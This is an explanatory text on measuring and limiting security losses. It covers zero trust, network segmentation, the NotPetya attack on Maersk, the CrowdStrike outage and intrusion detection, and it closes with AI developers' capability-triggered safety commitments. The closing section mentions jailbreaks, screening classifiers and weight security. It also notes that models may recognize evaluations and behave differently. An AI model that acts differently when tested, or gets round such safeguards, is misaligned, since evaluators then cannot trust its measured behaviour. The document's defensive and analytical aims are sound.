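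Those demonstrations show that commercial products can work under controlled conditions, but not how much they reduce real organizations' losses from intrusions. The companies that supplied the technology also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and many of their employees co-wrote the guide, although NIST says that naming a product doesn't mean endorsing it. The guide attributes the growing use of these architectures to "their effectiveness against both internal and external threats", but laboratory demonstrations are weak support for such a broad claim.

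In January 2022 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-22-09, which required US federal agencies to meet a set of zero trust goals by the end of September 2024. The goals included a complete inventory of devices, phishing-resistant logins, and encryption of traffic inside agency networks. Auditors can check whether an agency has met goals like these, but measuring harm requires separate figures on breaches. An agency could meet every goal and still lose its most sensitive records through an employee with valid access, while another could miss the deadline without suffering a serious breach.

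Figures for how much of an organization zero trust covers can mislead in a similar way. Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run old and new arrangements side by side for an indefinite period, and they suggest that attackers may turn to whatever hasn't yet changed. Suppose a company has put 80 of its 100 applications behind policy enforcement points. It can truthfully report 80% coverage, but if the payroll system is among the other 20, the payroll records may be no safer than before. The company would do better to report the share of its valuable data that zero trust protects. Surveys paid for by companies that sell zero trust products deserve extra caution because the sellers have a reason to count any partial installation as adoption. Forrester also has an interest because it sells research and advice on the subject, and Kindervag gave no figures to support his prediction that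 zero trust would reduce costs.

Comparing breaches at organizations that have adopted zero trust with breaches elsewhere wouldn't settle the matter either. Organizations that can afford a new security architecture can probably also afford to fix software flaws quickly and hire more analysts, so they might suffer less harm for other reasons. The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because a company that starts logging all its internal traffic may discover intrusions it would previously have missed, and its count of breaches could rise even as its security improves.

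Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still had to develop measures of zero trust's success. A company with a red team could make a modest start by giving the team one ordinary employee's login and laptop before adopting zero trust, and counting how many records they can reach in a week. It could repeat the test afterwards with a similar employee's login and laptop, ideally using a different team that doesn't already know the company's systems. This would show how far an intruder can get from one compromised account, though not how often intruders obtain one.

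## Limiting how far one compromise can spread

The number of records a red team can reach with one employee's login and laptop depends on what the laptop connects to, directly or through other systems. The same break-in may compromise a single laptop at one company and the entire network at another.

### What an intruder can reach

The accounting firm's administrator can work out blast radius by drawing a directed graph. She draws a dot for each machine, account and store of files, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever control of the first lets someone take over, read or damage the second. The blast radius of a dot is every dot she can reach by following arrows from it, in any number of steps.

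Suppose a receptionist's account can open only her mail, browser, calendar and word processor. An administrator logs in to her computer to fix a printer, and Windows keeps a copy of the administrator's login in memory. An intruder on that computer can then use the administrator's account to reach the file server, the payroll database and the backups.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "domain" for what can be reached in the first step, defined as the "set of objects that currently may be directly accessed by a principal". A principal is whoever or whatever holds the permissions. The receptionist's domain is four programs, but her computer's blast radius this morning is most of the firm. An auditor who checks accounts one at a time sees only their domains and misses the blast radius.

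The same article is the classic source for least privilege, the principle that each user and program should have only the access it needs. Applying it removes arrows from the drawing. This limits the harm from mistakes as well as attacks, but people tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs.

Segmentation removes many of an attacker's routes between systems at once. An organization divides its network into sections and blocks all connections between them except those it has permitted. Short-lived credentials are logins or keys that stop working after a set time, such as an hour, so an attacker who steals one can use it only briefly to reach other systems.

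### One thousand machines and one password

In a flat network, any machine can connect to any other. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and an intruder can take over any machine he can connect to. In practice he would fail on some of them, so the figures below are upper limits.

| Arrangement | Other machines within reach of the first |
|---|---|
| Flat network | 999 |
| 20 closed segments of 50 machines | 49 |
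| The same segments, with one administrator password valid everywhere | 999 |
| The same segments, with a different administrator password in each | 49 |

The third row assumes that the intruder finds a copy of the password on one of the 50 machines he can reach. Even if only 1% of the company's machines hold a copy at any moment, scattered at random, a segment of 50 has a 39% chance of containing at least one. If 10% do, the chance is 99.5%.

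Short-lived credentials leave fewer usable copies on machines. Suppose the 1% arises because an administrator visits each machine once every 100 days and her login remains usable there for a day. If it expired after an hour, the chance of finding a usable copy in the segment would drop from 39% to about 2%. This protects the company well against malware that spreads within minutes, but a patient intruder can wait for her next visit. To contain him, the company needs the arrangement in the last row, where the login he steals works in only one segment.

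Closed segments are also unrealistic, because staff need mail, printers and backups. If all 20 segments share a backup server that can install software on every machine, an intruder who takes over the server can reach the other 999 machines without any password. A diagram of the network would still show 20 separate segments, but the blast radius depends on what they share, and the people who drew the diagram may not know about all of it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to minimize any mechanism that many users share and all depend on.

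On many company networks, the most important shared mechanism is the domain controller, a server that runs Microsoft's Active Directory software and checks logins for all the other servers. Its database covers every user account, including the most powerful, according to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025). An attacker who copies the database gets a hash, or scrambled form, of every password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* warns that attackers target Active Directory to gain privileges and move across networks.

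### NotPetya at Maersk

A.P. Moller-Maersk, a Danish company that ships about a fifth of the world's containers, had this kind of hidden dependency. On 27 June 2017 it lost most of its Windows computers to NotPetya, a program that displayed a ransom demand but was built to wreck machines. The US and British governments later attributed NotPetya to Russia, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018).

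NotPetya reached Maersk through software that the company had good reason to trust. The attackers hid it in an automatic update to MeDoc, a program that companies with business in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* places the first infected Maersk computer in the company's Odessa offices.

Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports a 2019 talk in which Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, explained how NotPetya spread through the company. It first tried a known Windows flaw, which Maersk had already fixed, and then used "pass the hash", in which an attacker uses a stolen password hash to log in elsewhere without learning the password. The day before the attack, a domain administrator, whose account had power over the whole Windows network, had logged on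 to the server running MeDoc, taken an inventory and logged off. NotPetya stole his login first. Banks said the program "basically ran out of things to infect" within seven minutes, after infecting 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers.

These figures are rough, since Banks gave Maersk's total as 6,200 servers in the same talk. But if the seven-minute figure is even roughly right, staff had no chance to stop the spread by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, a report of a later talk by Banks, says that he ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours. In Copenhagen, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

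Maersk's *Q2 2017 report* (2017) said that the company kept full control of its ships and that NotPetya mainly damaged its three container businesses. Its tanker and oil businesses were largely spared, but the company did not explain whether separate networks, the shutdown or chance had protected them. Linux machines and mainframes also survived, according to Banks, because NotPetya infected only Windows.

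On land, the company improvised. The Los Angeles Times article *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) describes staff using WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes to get goods off ships. Maersk's terminal in Los Angeles, the port's largest, closed until 1 July. Port authorities elsewhere let the company move containers for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards. Banks credited this to Maersk's openness about the attack and said 95% of containers arrived on time.

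Rebuilding the network depended on recovering Active Directory, which holds the accounts that everything else uses to log in. Domain controllers keep copies of one another's data, so a company can lose one without much trouble, but NotPetya hit all but one of Maersk's at once. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* puts the number at 150 and says Maersk had no backups. The remaining one survived because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos had taken it offline. A local administrator removed its hard drive, and the company jet collected him and the drive. This saved up to four weeks, by Banks's estimate. The Cipher Brief places the surviving machine in Ghana, but Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* also gives Lagos, citing another Maersk security chief, and company officers are more likely to be right.

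Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Getting the business fully back online took three months, according to Banks, with 10,000 extra people from the consultancies Deloitte and IBM. The two accounts are compatible if Snabe was describing the basic reinstallation.

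The cost figures are harder to reconcile. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) puts the effect on profitability at $250–300 million. In 2019, Banks put lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 he put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The annual report is the safer source because the company published it within months of the attack and had to answer to shareholders for it. The $700 million may include security improvements that Maersk would have needed anyway.

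### When the defensive tool fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar outage by accident. It sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that the company released a configuration update that day "as part of regular operations". More than 8 million Windows systems then crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

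Falcon has deep access to Windows so that it can watch other programs and resist attempts to switch it off, which means a fault in it can bring down the whole machine. The Hacker News (2024) traces this particular fault to a feature that CrowdStrike had added to detect novel attack techniques. The feature's number of inputs was set differently in two parts of the software, and CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch. Adding the feature exposed customers to a threat that few of them are likely to have listed.

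Segmentation could have done little to contain either outage at the point of entry, because MeDoc and Falcon both received updates from their makers over connections that their users had permitted. NotPetya then needed a stolen login to spread beyond the MeDoc server, whereas CrowdStrike sent its faulty file straight to machines in every segment of its customers' networks. Least privilege is also weak protection against a faulty security tool, because the tool may need extensive access to do its job. Variety in operating systems was mainly what limited the damage from CrowdStrike's file. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Linux and macOS machines didn't use the file and weren't affected.

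Companies would still be wrong to go without such tools. Suppose a company with 1,000 computers loses 20 a year to intruders, and a security tool would reduce that to five. Suppose also that the tool has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that disables all 1,000, an average loss of ten a year. With the tool, the company loses an average of 15 computers a year instead of 20, but it accepts a small chance of losing all 1,000 in one day. It could put half its computers on a rival product with the same failure rate. The average loss would stay the same, but the chance of losing all 1,000 in a year would fall to 0.01% if the two products fail independently. The company would have to pay for both products and train its staff on both.

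Sending updates out in stages is cheaper. If a supplier updates 1% of 8 million machines and waits an hour, a fault like this one disables 80,000. However, the other 99% spend that hour without the update's protection, and NotPetya took only seven minutes. A supplier might reasonably skip the wait during a fast-moving attack, but it would then be taking the greatest risk of a faulty update when one would harm customers most. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Reviews make a faulty update less likely but do not limit how many machines it reaches.

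### How much separation reduces losses

At a previous employer of Banks's in the payments industry, nobody had permanent administrator rights. Staff requested them for a particular change and received them for a limited period. Banks guessed that with the same arrangement at Maersk, NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 of the company's machines instead of 55,000.

The direction of Banks's estimate is plausible, because the program used the administrator's login to spread across the network. The size is much less certain. Banks was guessing about an event that didn't happen, and by then he was removing permanent administrator rights across Maersk, so he had a reason to think well of the policy. The administrator who took the inventory might also have received temporary rights for that job, and if they had lasted two days, NotPetya could still have used them. The estimate also concerns short-lived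 privileges, so it is little help in judging what dividing the network would have achieved.

He also described a later attack by Bad Rabbit, a related program, which infected a Maersk employee's computer in Russia and spread no further. Banks credited a system that Maersk had since installed to disconnect suspicious machines automatically. But the company had changed much else since 2017, including its administrators' rights, and he acknowledged that the two attacks weren't identical. This one case can't show which change contained the infection, or whether Bad Rabbit would have spread far in the old network.

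Insurance claims could support a better estimate, because insurers see losses at many companies and often ask applicants about their defences. The simplest study would compare the average claim from companies with and without segmented networks. As with zero trust, it would have to allow for company size and for the other precautions that richer companies can afford. Insurers may also turn away applicants with the weakest defences, which would remove the worst networks from the data. And a company can truthfully report that its network is segmented even if one administrator password opens every segment.

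Government red teams can find that password, and their reports can show whether a boundary stopped them and how they got around it. The reports are less useful for estimating losses, because a red team doesn't destroy anything and the few organizations that agreed to a test may not resemble the rest. A before-and-after test, like the one for zero trust, would give better evidence, especially if the team started from several randomly chosen machines. The organization would have to delay its other security improvements until the second test, and might reasonably refuse.

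A company needs less evidence to adopt the cheaper measures than the expensive ones. Giving each segment its own administrator login is fairly cheap, and the calculation strongly favors it even if Banks's estimate is ten times too optimistic. Dividing an old network into 20 segments can take years and interrupt work that nobody knew depended on the old connections, so a company has more reason to ask for measured results before paying for it.

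## Detecting intruders and recovering from them

Separate logins and closed segments slow an intruder down, but somebody still has to find him. Dwell time runs from the intruder's entry to his detection. Time to contain runs from detection until he can do no more damage, and time to restore runs from then until the organization's essential work resumes. Suppose a thief enters the accounting firm's network on 1 March, the administrator notices him on the 15th and cuts him off on the 16th, and the staff can prepare tax returns again on the 20th. The dwell time is 14 days, the time to contain is one day and the time to restore is four days. The "hours until containment" in the expected-loss formula are the dwell time plus the time to contain.

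### Mandiant's yearly medians

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for its clients. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 416 days in 2011 and fell to its lowest point, 10 days, in 2023.

The cases are targeted attacks on organizations that brought Mandiant in. They leave out break-ins that victims handled alone and those nobody has discovered. Better monitoring can therefore push the median up, because a company that finds a spy who arrived two years ago adds a long case to the data.

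Kutscher (2022) concluded in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* that organizations were detecting attacks faster. A less flattering explanation is that a gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself. Suppose ten thefts are discovered after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 days, so that the median detection time is 55 days. Adding five ransomware cases, each revealed by the gang after five days, lowers the median of all 15 to 30 days, although nobody has got better at finding thieves.

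Something like this happened in 2020. According to SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor*, ransomware grew from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's cases, while the median time to detect an intrusion fell from 56 days to 24. In the Americas, where more than a quarter of cases involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware cases decreased, the median rose from 54 days to 76.

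| Year | Median, all cases | Ransomware's share of cases | Median, ransomware | Median, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 days | 25% | 5 days | 45 days |
| 2024 | 11 days | 21% | 6 days | Between 8 and 30 days |
| 2025 | 14 days | 13% | 9 days | Between 8 and 30 days |

Detection seems to have improved as well, judging by the last column. Mandiant gives only ranges for the other cases in 2025, but 59% of them came to light within 30 days, so their median was at most 30 days, compared with 45 in 2020. Attackers announced themselves in 10% of these cases too, usually to demand money. Excluding those, more than half still came to light within 30 days.

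Mandiant attributes the rise in 2025 mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. Both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Ransomware's smaller share of cases contributed less. It accounts for only about 0.6 points of the 3.6-percentage-point fall in the proportion of cases found within a week.

Trends in dwell time can differ between security companies' clients. Sophos' *Attacker Dwell Time Increased by 36 Percent* (2022) reports that the median among cases its response team handled rose from 11 days to 15 in 2021, while Mandiant's median fell from 24 days to 21.

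A shorter dwell time doesn't guarantee less damage either. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* notes that a ransomware gang may need only four days. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant's own red teams take five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. A company with the 2025 median dwell time would typically detect them a week after that.

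### Signatures, unusual behaviour and bait

Signature-based detection looks for known attacks, but attackers and their tools keep changing. Of the 224 families of malware that Mandiant encountered in its 2025 investigations, 126 were new to its catalogue that year, as were 205 of the 288 groups of attackers. Beacon, a hacking program, appeared in 28% of its cases in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Ransomware gangs also rely heavily on legitimate tools, such as the file-compression program RAR, and if a firm raised an alarm whenever someone compressed a file, most of the alarms would come from its own staff doing ordinary work.

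Attackers' methods change more slowly than their software. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) compares its cases with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, and finds that the most common ones have been "remarkably stable" for several years. In nearly half the 2024 cases, for example, intruders used the tools that let administrators run typed commands or scripts. A list of techniques therefore stays useful for longer than a list of malicious files, though it still covers only known techniques.

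Anomaly detection starts from a record of normal activity and flags departures from it, such as an employee opening far more personnel files than usual. It can catch an intruder whose method is new. But unusual activity is often innocent, as when a clerk works late before an audit, and a patient intruder can stay within the normal range.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends moving from fixed signs of known attacks towards anomaly detection, and lists behaviour to watch for, including unauthorized access to network equipment and bulk requests for data. Someone therefore has to choose which behaviour to measure and where. Some spies hide in routers and similar devices that can't run the usual monitoring software, so even very strange behaviour there may go unrecorded. An organization that uses anomaly detection can work from a shorter list of attacks than signatures require, but it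 needs a better list of its own equipment.

Deception uses bait to detect intruders, however they got in. The administrator at the accounting firm could create an account called "backup-admin", give it no access to anything, and leave its password in a file on the server. No honest user has a reason to try that password, so anyone who does is probably an intruder looking for a way to spread.

Bait depends on a guess about what the intruder will want once inside. A dismissed employee who already has the client list's password will go straight to the list and never touch the bait. A careful intruder may also recognize the bait, so the administrator should plant several kinds and tell as few people as possible about them.

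### Ten malicious events among ten million

Detectors that look accurate can still overwhelm their users with false alarms, because malicious events are rare. Suppose a large company records 10 million events a day, such as logins and opened files, and 10 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day
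- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a day
- Chance that a given alarm is real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 834 hours a day, or the full working day of 104 people. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would reduce false alarms to about 100 a day, and roughly one alarm in 11 would be real.

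The company may be able to use a less sensitive detector, because an intruder usually causes more than one event. Suppose one intruder causes all ten malicious events, and the less sensitive detector has only a 30% chance of catching each one but raises 100 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. If its misses are independent, its chance of catching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But it may miss all ten if the intruder uses only tools that it ignores.

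The same arithmetic shows why bait, such as a planted password, is appealing. The accounting firm had a 20% chance of a break-in each year. If half of all intruders try the planted password, it raises one true alarm every ten years on average. If a curious employee also sets it off once every five years, one alarm in three is real. The planted password would miss half the intruders, but it would raise so few alarms that the administrator could investigate every one.

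### When the attacker is faster than the analyst

Some criminals specialize in breaking into systems and then pass their access to gangs that do the damage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) puts the median time between the break-in and this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The criminals who break in often now install the gang's preferred tools straight away. If an analyst leaves a minor alert for a few hours, a much more dangerous group may already have access by then.

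However, 22 seconds is only the time until the gang can get in, and it may then wait days before it acts. The median ransomware case in 2025 still had a dwell time of nine days, three more than in 2024. The *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) carries the headline that attacks are now four times faster, and it urges companies to use AI to contain threats "at machine speed". Its publisher, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that do this. There is good evidence that particular steps have become too fast for people to respond to, but weaker evidence that whole attacks have.

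AI isn't clearly the reason either. Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to work faster, but that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures. His figures stop at the end of that year, so they can't show how fast attackers work with the AI models released since.

Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, which is hard for a team that gets 10,000 false alarms a day. It also suggests linking related alerts and giving staff a set of approved tools, so that any other tool stands out. The approved set is a mild form of default deny, and it reduces false alarms.

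The remaining option is to let software respond. An automatic rule can disconnect a laptop within seconds, at any hour, but it will also do so for false alarms. Suppose an hour's disconnection costs the accounting firm $100 in lost work and, when the alarm is real, prevents $20,000 of damage. The rule saves money on average if more than one alarm in 200 is real. One in three alarms from the planted password is real, which is well above that threshold, but the large company's detector, with one in 1,000, would fall below it. Disconnecting the file server in the week when tax returns are due might cost $10,000 an hour. More than half of the alarms would then have to be real, so even the planted password wouldn't be reliable enough.

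An intruder who discovers the rule can also use it against the firm. If he tries the planted password from each partner's laptop, the firm will disconnect all its partners. And because the software must be able to disconnect any machine, a fault in it could stop the whole office, much as CrowdStrike's update disrupted its customers. The safest actions to automate are small and easy to undo, such as ending one login session or isolating one laptop until somebody has checked it.

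### Designing for recovery

NIST's guide to cyber-resilient systems, Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2 (2021), defines resilience as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. It also assumes breach. At the accounting firm, the four abilities might look like this:

- Anticipate: the partners decide which work can't stop, and the administrator prepares backups and spare laptops.
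- Withstand: during an attack, staff work only on returns due that week, using printed client files and a separate telephone line.
- Recover: the administrator rebuilds the file server from a clean copy and checks the restored files.
- Adapt: she closes the route the intruder used and changes the plan where it failed.

The guide lists deception, segmentation and least privilege among many ways to achieve resilience, but an organization would need other evidence to know how much each one reduces its losses. Anticipation also takes less foresight than the word suggests, because the firm can prepare to lose its file server without predicting whether the cause will be a virus, a burst pipe or an administrator's mistake.

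Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford had made a similar case in the early 2000s under the name recovery-oriented computing. They argued that hardware faults, software bugs and human mistakes will always happen, so engineers should work as hard on quick repair as on preventing failure. Availability, the fraction of time for which a system works, shows why:

Availability = average time between failures ÷ (average time between failures + average repair time)

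In this formula, the time between failures counts only the hours when the system is working. A server that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99.0% of the time. Making failures ten times rarer or repairs ten times faster raises that to 99.9%. Engineers can test a one-hour repair in an afternoon, but they would have to wait about 14 months to see a typical gap of 10,000 hours between failures.

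Attackers complicate this reasoning because, unlike a burst pipe, they can return and exploit the same flaw in a restored server, so recovery needs adaptation. They also attack the means of recovery. Mandiant describes ransomware gangs that find and delete a company's backups before encrypting anything. It advises companies to keep copies that are offline or that nobody can alter, to rebuild in a separate environment where they can check for infection, and to plan for losing their entire login system, as Maersk nearly did.

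The only way for a company to learn whether its backups work is to restore from them. The accounting firm's quarterly test, in which the administrator takes the file server offline and times the recovery, is a small example of a failure drill. Netflix goes further. Its Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the results. Because the engineers know that any server may be switched off, they have a strong reason to build services that can run without it. These drills can cause real outages, so a hospital would want to begin with equipment that no patient depends on.

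### Harm that a backup can't undo

A backup can restore a wiped server because a copy of a file is as good as the original. For the same reason, it can't make stolen data secret again: if a thief copies a tax return from a firm's server, his copy is as good as the firm's, and nothing the firm does to its own computers will delete it.

An administrator can make some stolen secrets, such as passwords, useless by changing them. But a client can't change last year's income or his medical history, and a company can't recall a product design or the weights of an AI model from someone who has copied them.

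Wiping a server can cause irreversible harm as well. If a hospital loses its records for an hour, a patient could die because a doctor gives him a drug he is allergic to. The planner therefore has to consider both whether a system can be repaired and what could happen to people before it is.

Ransomware that also steals data combines both kinds of harm. A gang copies the accounting firm's files, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private. Good backups let the firm restore its files without paying, but they don't keep the copies private. Paying might persuade the gang not to publish, but the firm couldn't check that the gang had deleted its copies. In the earlier invented figures, a break-in cost the firm $270,000, of which $100,000 was irreversible harm to clients. Even a recovery fast enough to eliminate all the other costs would leave that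 $100,000.

In 2025, 13% of Mandiant's investigations involved ransomware, including 6% in which the attackers also used stolen data for extortion. Another 10% involved extortion with stolen data but no encryption. Stolen data therefore played a part in about 70% of the extortion cases, and backups could have resolved at most the other 30%. The harm can also continue long after the break-in. Mandiant found criminals using stolen personal details to make later telephone scams more convincing.

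Detection limits this kind of harm only if the company finds the thief before he has finished copying. Under the limit described earlier, he can copy 70 records a day unnoticed. If the company found him after 14 days, ten of them working days, he would have 700 of its 10,000 records. Without the limit, he would have all of them by the second day.

A company may be unable to establish what it has lost. According to Mandiant, intrusions involving Brickstorm, a program that spies have hidden in network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so a company that discovers such an intrusion may have no record of the first ten months and may have to tell all its clients to assume their data was stolen.

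## What an AI safety trigger must know in advance

If a terrorist uses an AI model's advice to make and release a virus, the model's developer can't undo the deaths by responding quickly. It has to act beforehand, so it needs some idea of what to prevent. The leading developers mainly rely on if-then commitments for this, usually triggered by a dangerous capability.

### From a named hazard to a safeguard

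The main example in Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. His notes suggest this might mean that someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, succeeds more than 10% of the time.

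The ideal test would set this task for two groups of novices, give the model to only one group, and compare the results, but nobody could run it safely. Developers could instead use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers badly probably can't replace an expert, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

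Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer may release it only if safeguards reliably prevent determined users from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defined a similar trigger, prepared safeguards for it and put them in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic said it was preparing safeguards that included classifiers to screen requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and rapid responses to new jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model break its rules. In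 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with protections of this kind because, after testing the model, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Many of the planned safeguards came from computer security. Staff computers would run only approved software, access to the weights would be temporary and require a colleague's approval, and fake weights would bait intruders. Anthropic had to name a hazard to set the trigger, but these measures would also hinder a thief whose motive nobody had listed.

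OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar promises. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's original framework rated models from low to critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated critical. Its April 2025 revision kept only the top two levels. A model rated high needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined critical capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case, so its triggers were more specific than its responses. Later versions recommend security levels for particular capabilities.

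### Five things to know beforehand

For a trigger to work as intended, the developer needs to know five things in advance:

1. The category of harm.
2. The threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards.
3. A test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. A safeguard that is good enough.
5. How much warning it will have, so that the safeguard is ready in time.

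If a developer has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. This figure somewhat underestimates protection, because some errors don't make the trigger less safe. For example, a threshold set too low costs money and delays useful products, but it doesn't let a dangerous model through.

**The category.** Aircraft engineers have decades of experience listing hazards and still miss some. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that investigators have traced software-related failures in modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard. No modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check software against those requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not properly addressed a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby complain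 that the safety commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit don't explain how the hazards were chosen.

The developers' lists vary. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of this ability it had specified didn't require stronger safeguards. It then added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, a hazard that has since become much more pressing.

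That research threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic now considers it met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, at double the earlier rate. The second criterion also requires that automated research plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the developer's resources, a year at the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

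The February 2026 wording could also be read as meaning that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic ruled out in April. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the previous year, its models' capabilities had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Informal estimates by employees are weak evidence, but they would have put Anthropic far over a productivity threshold while the measured rate of progress was still just under double the earlier rate.

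Setting a threshold also requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and better forecasts can't settle that. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies are making this judgement for everyone else. They contrast the companies with Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. A legislature could debate Starr's number much more easily than the phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's weapons threshold.

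**The test.** A test can underestimate a model if testers don't draw out its best work. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently, a newer problem that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations.

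Even a fair test may not give a clear answer. The 1.9 figure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that preventing jailbreaks was an unsolved problem, and that anyone who obtained a model's weights might be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic still says it can't guarantee that its protections against weapons misuse will hold as attackers adapt.

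A developer can also exclude a known type of attacker from its security standard. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its standard had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons hazard depended on many people having an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. That is plausible if the thief keeps the weights, but an insider who published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

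**The warning time.** Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin in scale between the models it tested and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support such precise predictions. Faster progress also shortens the warning that any fixed margin provides. A sixfold margin would last about ten months if effective scale grew ninefold a year, and about five months if it grew 81-fold.

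The best-documented failure of warning concerns the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Relying on expectations is sensible when evidence arrives late, but Anthropic hasn't said publicly which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

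### What a trigger can do without a forecast

People can agree on a trigger without predicting when a capability will arrive. Someone who expects AI to offer expert weapons advice next year can accept the same commitment as someone who thinks it never will. If it never does, the developer pays for little beyond the tests. Commitments also help with planning. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic saying that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have the required safeguards ready.

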